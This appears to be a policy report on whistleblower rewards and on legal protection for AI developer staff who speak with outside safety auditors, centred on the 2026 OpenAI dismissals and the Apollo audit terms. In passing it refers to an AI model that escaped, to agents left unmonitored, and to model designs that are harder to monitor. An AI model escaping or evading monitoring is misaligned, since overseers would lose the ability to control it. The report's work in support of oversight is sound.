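The evidence suggests that larger rewards did not mainly attract bad cases, although critics say that rewards encourage false or trivial claims. When rewards were larger, the government spent more time on the average case and joined more cases. Dyck and colleagues also found a lower share of frivolous lawsuits in healthcare than in other industries. Still, fewer than 30% of the lawsuits in Dey and colleagues' sample ended in a settlement, so many companies had to defend themselves against cases that were weak or hard to prove.

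Dey and colleagues found no sign that rewards lead employees to bypass their managers and go straight to the government. Their estimates are consistent with a drop of at most about 1.5 percentage points in the share of whistleblowers who reported internally first. The SEC tries to remove the incentive to skip internal reporting by treating employees who report internally and then come to it within 120 days as if they had contacted it on the date of their internal report.

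The objection that rewards encourage delay has the least evidence for or against it. A whistleblower's award grows with the fraud. If the likely penalty would rise from $100 million to $150 million over the next year, an employee expecting a 20% share could gain $10 million by waiting. But only the first person to file a False Claims Act lawsuit about a particular fraud can collect. Waiting would raise the expected award only if the chance of a colleague filing first were below one in three, since two-thirds of $30 million is $20 million. An employee who is sure that nobody else knows therefore has a financial incentive to wait. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, though it may struggle to prove when the employee first understood that there was fraud.

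### Could rewards work for AI?

The existing programmes cover some misconduct at AI developers. If a company lied to investors about its safety tests, an employee could report it to the SEC. If it sold a model to a government department by claiming to have done tests it had skipped, an employee might be able to sue under the False Claims Act.

Most warnings about AI safety wouldn't earn a reward under either programme, because they wouldn't lead to a penalty that could be shared with the whistleblower. For example, a Colorado bill cited by LawAI would have protected AI workers who reported a substantial risk to the public even if the developer was complying with every law. Such protection can keep someone in a job, but if the developer has broken no law, there is no fine from which to pay a reward.

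Even where a developer has broken a safety law, the penalty may be too small to fund a large reward. The maximum for a first violation of the Illinois audit law is $1 million. If the state shared that penalty with a whistleblower at the SEC's rates, which the law doesn't provide for, the whistleblower would get between $100,000 and $300,000. With a one-in-four chance of success, the reward would be worth between $25,000 and $75,000 on average, at most about ten weeks' pay for someone earning $400,000 a year.

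European penalties could finance much larger rewards. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the AI Act, so a whistleblower who received 10% of the fine could get up to €60 million. But as Dey and colleagues point out, the EU's Whistleblower Directive doesn't require countries to offer rewards. A reward that large would also make it easy for the company to suggest that the whistleblower had exaggerated the danger to get rich.

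A more basic difficulty is deciding whether a warning was right. Accountants can measure the loss from a fraud. But suppose an engineer correctly estimates a 5% chance that releasing a model will lead to a disaster. If the company ignores her, there is a 95% chance that no disaster will follow and she will look like an alarmist. If it repairs the fault, nobody can prove that she prevented one. A programme that paid only after a disaster would rarely reward warnings like hers.

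It would make more sense to reward AI workers for revealing hidden facts that someone else can check. An auditor can check whether a monitoring system failed its tests, whether managers had seen the results, or whether the company had failed to tell the state that a model had escaped, but nobody can verify that a model would have caused a catastrophe. A public fund could pay a fixed amount for each serious finding that an auditor confirmed. Employees would have no reason to wait, because the amount would not grow with the danger. The state could also pay less for information that had become less useful.

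But the payment would have to be large to change many people's minds. The $140,000 that Dey and colleagues estimate is about three years' pay for a typical American employee but only about four months' pay for a researcher earning $400,000, who may also have unvested shares worth millions. Foreign workers may have even more to lose. Someone on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. The whistleblowers in the networking-site sample went more than a year between jobs on average.

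A reputation for disloyalty could also do more damage in AI than in most fields. Of the 89 whistleblowers with online profiles, 35% moved to another industry for their next job. An accountant can usually find accounting work in another industry, but a specialist in training frontier models has only a few possible employers. If they all avoid her, she can no longer do the work she trained for, and a court order against her old company would not change that.

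Nobody knows how many AI workers have kept quiet for these reasons. AIWI has examined the cases of six publicly named AI and technology whistleblowers. All six tried internal channels first, and some change at the company followed in every case. But these cases are a poor guide to what happens to other workers, because someone who raised a concern, got nowhere and gave up would probably never have become publicly known.

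A survey could reach some of these people. AIWI has developed one with Coventry University for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The core questions take about five minutes and cover what might worry people, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they could use. Respondents don't have to name their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI asks about details that only people working in these companies should know.

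AIWI has promised a report, but as of June 2026 its survey page gave neither results nor the number of respondents. No other public survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask frontier developers' staff about speaking up and give its sample size. Any results from AIWI will need careful reading, because workers with a grievance may be the most eager to take part and frightened workers the least.

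## Employees who talk to outside auditors

Employees who would never go to a regulator or a newspaper may still answer an auditor's questions, because the company invited the auditor in and answering seems like part of the job. But managers may later decide that an employee said too much, and California's whistleblower laws don't protect conversations with a private auditor.

### What documents leave out

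If a developer did not monitor one group of its AI agents, those agents will not appear in the monitoring records it gives an auditor, and the auditor may conclude that the monitoring worked well. An engineer who helped set up the monitoring could quickly point out the gap.

Staff also know which rules people follow in practice. For example, a written policy may let any researcher ask for a release to be delayed, but the team may remember that the last person who asked was punished for it.

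Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said outside researchers should interview employees because "they help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio. Similarly, financial auditors of American public companies must question people besides senior managers about the risk of fraud, since managers are often in the best position to commit it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

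Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood.

Wang, Balesni and Korbak had all recently voiced alarm in public, as thezvi recounts. Wang had signed a petition for slower AI development with more than a thousand other people at AI companies. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very glad he was allowed to say so.

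OpenAI first announced that it had parted ways with three people it didn't name for breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's safety leadership, and each gave an account on social media. The table draws on KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, The Indian Express (2026) and Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

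| | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, and the stated reason was a pretext |
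| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had once needed access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. She told an executive when she opened a sensitive message by accident |

Only Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI objected to their contact with outsiders. Wang's dispute is about a mailbox, although she too warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Korbak says he got no details and nothing in writing. In their letter, the three wrote that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders, and had followed the working norms of the time. They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that are harder to monitor.

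OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied that the decisions were related to raising concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. According to KJZZ, it also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and support open dialogue with outside safety researchers.

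Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, or that Korbak's job included dealing with METR. OpenAI's own wording implies that contact with an outside group was part, but not all, of the matter. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke any rule, whether their superiors had approved what they did, and why OpenAI acted.

Outsiders can't settle these questions because they can't see the messages, the access logs, the findings of OpenAI's investigation or the rules that applied at the time. METR must know what Korbak told it but declined to comment. It may have owed OpenAI confidentiality or wanted to stay out of an employment dispute. It was also waiting to learn how much access OpenAI would give it next.

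The circumstances fit either account. OpenAI had tolerated public criticism from these researchers and other employees, so criticism alone doesn't explain why it dismissed these three. But they were unusually prominent critics, two of them knew the outside investigators well, and all three dismissals came within days, while OpenAI was still deciding what access to give its new auditors. Its refusal to give details is equally hard to interpret. Even thezvi, who is sceptical of the company, accepts that it may have legal, ethical and practical reasons for keeping quiet.

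An earlier dismissal shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from ordinary safety work. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says the company called it a leak when he sent a document about safety and security to three outside researchers for comment. He believes he was really dismissed for warning the board about poor security, which OpenAI denied. Aschenbrenner knew what he was accused of, but as thezvi notes, the specific accusation made OpenAI look worse, which may be one reason the company was vague in 2026.

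Vague reasons will frighten colleagues even if OpenAI is in the right, because nobody else can tell which conversations would break the rules. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is his account of what they told him, and OpenAI's current staff have said little in public. The letter asked the company to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

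None of the three researchers appears to have filed a public complaint or lawsuit by early December, and no authority has published a finding about the dismissals. California's lawsuit against OpenAI accuses it of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. But the state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so a judge could decide the case without mentioning the three researchers.

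### What SB 53 would mean for them

California's SB 53 doesn't protect employees for talking to an outside auditor such as METR. It protects reports only to managers, the attorney general, federal authorities and "another covered employee" who can act on the report. An embedded auditor with full power to investigate doesn't qualify, even if the developer hired them, because they work for a different organisation. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, has the same gap, since it refers to "another employee".

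The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, may well count as a federal authority. An engineer who described the same dangerous fault to the Center and to METR might therefore be protected only for the disclosure to the Center.

Korbak and Balesni would have a good argument that they were covered employees, since investigating the Hugging Face attack was work on the risk of critical safety incidents. It is less clear whether Wang was covered, because less is known about her duties. A court would look at each person's actual responsibilities, which may not be clear from a job title.

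Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for talking to METR. Even if he could prove that was the reason, he wouldn't have a claim under SB 53. OpenAI might even cite those conversations in its defence, as a separate and legitimate reason for the dismissal. Nobody has yet asked a court whether a company can legitimately punish an employee for being frank with an auditor it invited in.

His own theory would give him a stronger claim. If he warned managers that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents, he told people on SB 53's list. He would also need reasonable cause to believe that this posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that OpenAI had broken a rule, for example by departing from its published safety plan. A general worry about the direction of research might not be enough. If he met those conditions, he would benefit from SB 53's two-step test.

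Balesni and Wang would likewise have to point to something they reported internally before they lost their jobs, because the October letter came too late to have caused the dismissals. SB 53 protects disclosures, not the way an employee obtains information, so it wouldn't excuse improper access to an executive's mailbox if that is what happened. Wang could still argue that OpenAI used the alleged mailbox access as a pretext.

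SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk covers private statements as well as public ones. Suppose a manager tells an auditor that every agent is under supervision, and an engineer knows this is false. The law protects the engineer if they tell the attorney general that the company misled the auditor, but not if they correct the mistake by telling the auditor.

### The rules for talking to Apollo

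OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, announced on 16 November, sets out who may talk to the assessors and what the assessors can do with the answers. Some of these rules may also affect other assessors, since OpenAI lists "Employee discussions and attestation" among its general protocols for embedded assessments. Von Arx said only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

OpenAI has a list of pre-approved employees who can talk to Apollo. An engineer on the list could, for example, tell Apollo that a monitoring system was off for three weeks. If an employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with them, Boise State Public Radio reports. Apollo can also ask to speak with employees who aren't on the list.

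Under the terms quoted by thezvi, even after Apollo has heard the employee's account, it needs independent proof or a formal attestation from OpenAI before it can publish. System logs showing a three-week gap would be independent proof. If nobody kept the logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, and it can tell readers if OpenAI declines.

There are good reasons for rules like these. Engineers at a frontier developer know details of model designs and security that could do great harm in the wrong hands, and an approved list makes it harder for an impostor to get them to talk. Staff are also less likely to reveal a secret by accident if they know in advance what they may tell the auditor. Attestation keeps hearsay out of the report and commits the company to what it attests, and a false attestation about its handling of catastrophic risks could violate SB 53.

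The list may protect the people on it, because they can show that OpenAI allowed them to talk. In that respect, it partly meets the letter's request for clear rules. Korbak says talking to METR was his job, but he apparently had no document stating what he could tell it.

When OpenAI chooses which employees talk to the auditor, people with bad news may be left out, even if OpenAI isn't trying to hide anything. If 200 people work on a model and three of them know that a manager dropped a test after the model failed it, a random selection of 20 has a 73% chance of including none of the three. If a manager made the selection and preferred loyal or cheerful colleagues, that chance would rise to nearly 100%. The auditor would be much more likely to learn about the dropped test if it could choose people by what they had worked on, and if the three could approach it themselves.

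An employee who approaches Apollo has to accept that OpenAI will hear about it. Even if Apollo could keep her name out of the notice, the subject of her concern might identify her. After October, she could reasonably fear that contact with an outside group would count against her, whatever the truth about the three dismissals. All three former researchers objected to the November terms. According to thezvi's summary, they think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

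OpenAI might decline to attest to an employee's account because the employee was wrong, the answer would reveal a secret, or the truth was embarrassing. Readers who learn only that it declined can't tell which reason applies. Requiring OpenAI to give its reason to an independent body would help.

Apollo has used its right to discuss the limits of its work. Alex Meinke, who leads its research, complained that OpenAI had confined the work to one part of one model's training, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that is accurate, Apollo has even more need for employees who can tell it about the parts it did not examine.

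### Nuclear workers and company accountants

In the United States, 10 CFR 50.7 forbids a nuclear plant's operator and its contractors to fire or otherwise punish an employee for giving information about possible violations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects the plant. The rule also protects workers who raise the matter with their employer or are about to help with an NRC proceeding. The operator can't use an employment contract or a settlement to discourage workers from doing any of these things.

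Another rule, 10 CFR 19.15, lets inspectors consult workers privately as much as they think necessary for a thorough inspection. Workers can also bring a problem to an inspector privately. Under the November agreement, by contrast, Apollo must tell OpenAI when an employee who isn't on the list contacts it.

A nuclear worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can separately fine the operator or suspend its licence. The NRC can also act when workers only fear retaliation. In 2016 it sent a formal letter to the Tennessee Valley Authority because control-room operators at the Watts Bar plant didn't feel free to raise concerns. AI workers have no comparable regulator to act on reports of such fear.

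The rule still allows an operator to discipline or dismiss a nuclear worker for a legitimate reason, and it doesn't protect a worker who deliberately causes a violation without the employer's direction. Nuclear inspectors are government officials, so these rules don't show how to protect conversations with a private auditor.

Audits of company accounts are closer to the AI case, because the auditor is a private firm that the company pays. Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids directors, officers and anyone acting under their direction to coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. The SEC has said that violations could include threatening to cancel the auditor's contract, or trying to remove a partner from the audit for objecting to the company's figures. A finance director who told a clerk to lie to the auditor could also break the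 rule.

The ban in section 303 protects the audit more than the employee, because only the SEC can bring a civil case under it and a dismissed employee can't use it to get their job back. The Act's separate whistleblower section protects reports of certain frauds to "such other person working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. A hired auditor might fit that description, though the section doesn't mention auditors. SB 53 says "covered employee" instead of "person working for the employer", so the same argument can't be made under it.

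Lawmakers can make clear that disclosures to an auditor are protected by naming the auditor in the law. A British order of 1999 listed the outside bodies to which workers could make protected disclosures. The list included auditors, some of them private firms, who were appointed to examine the accounts of councils and health bodies. The EU's Whistleblower Directive lets a company have an outsider run its internal reporting channel, and its preamble gives auditors as an example. A developer in Europe could therefore make its auditor an official recipient of reports, and employees who reported to the auditor would have the same legal protection as those who reported to the company.

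### Terms that would protect AI staff

Adding auditors to SB 53's list of recipients would be the simplest reform, but it would leave most useful answers to an auditor unprotected, because SB 53 covers only information about violations or catastrophic dangers. An engineer who says "we stopped running that test in June" may not know whether it mattered. The law would need to protect any worker, including a contractor, who in good faith gives an auditor information relevant to the audit.

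Workers would also need to be able to speak privately with auditors, as nuclear plant workers can with inspectors. The auditor should be free to choose whom to interview, and shouldn't have to tell the company who came forward. Illinois's audit law will give auditors access to relevant materials from 2028, but that access will be less useful if employees are afraid to tell auditors which files to read.

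A developer can protect its real secrets by limiting how information leaves the building, without controlling which employees speak. The rules could depend on how dangerous the information is:

| Information | Can an employee tell the auditor? | Can the auditor publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about safety work, such as a dropped test or a monitor that was off | Yes, privately | Yes, if records or the company confirm it; otherwise only as an unconfirmed account from several people, with the company's reply |
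| Trade secrets that matter to the audit, such as a training method | Yes, on the company's premises or a secure system | No, but a regulator could see the full report |
| Model weights, passwords and unrelated personal data | No; the auditor would have to ask the company | No |

If audit reports could include employees' accounts that neither the company nor any document confirms, they would sometimes contain false allegations. Requiring several independent witnesses and printing the company's reply would reduce this risk, though colleagues can share the same mistake. A more cautious law might allow such accounts to go only to a regulator. Either arrangement would be better for the public than letting the company keep an undocumented fact out of the report by declining to confirm it.

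Protection for talking to auditors shouldn't cover every way of getting evidence. An engineer could safely tell the auditor that a memo existed, but not break into a mailbox to copy it. The auditor could then ask for the memo, and the company would have to hand it over or explain why it refused. A ban on misleading or coaching witnesses, modelled on section 303, would make it riskier for managers to tell staff what to say.

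Without a new law, a developer could promise in its contract with the auditor not to punish employees for talking to the auditor, and state that employees can enforce the promise themselves. California law generally lets people enforce a contract that two other parties made expressly for their benefit, so this promise would protect employees better than a company policy would. The contract could also require the developer to give written reasons for dismissing anyone who had spoken to the auditor. OpenAI could include such terms in the second assessment it plans with Transluce for early 2027.

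If METR's agreement with OpenAI had contained these terms, OpenAI could still have dismissed Korbak for passing on something METR had no right to receive. But the company would have had to tell him in writing what it accused him of passing on, and he could have asked a judge whether the accusation was true. The terms would have done little to resolve the dispute over Wang's access to an executive's email.
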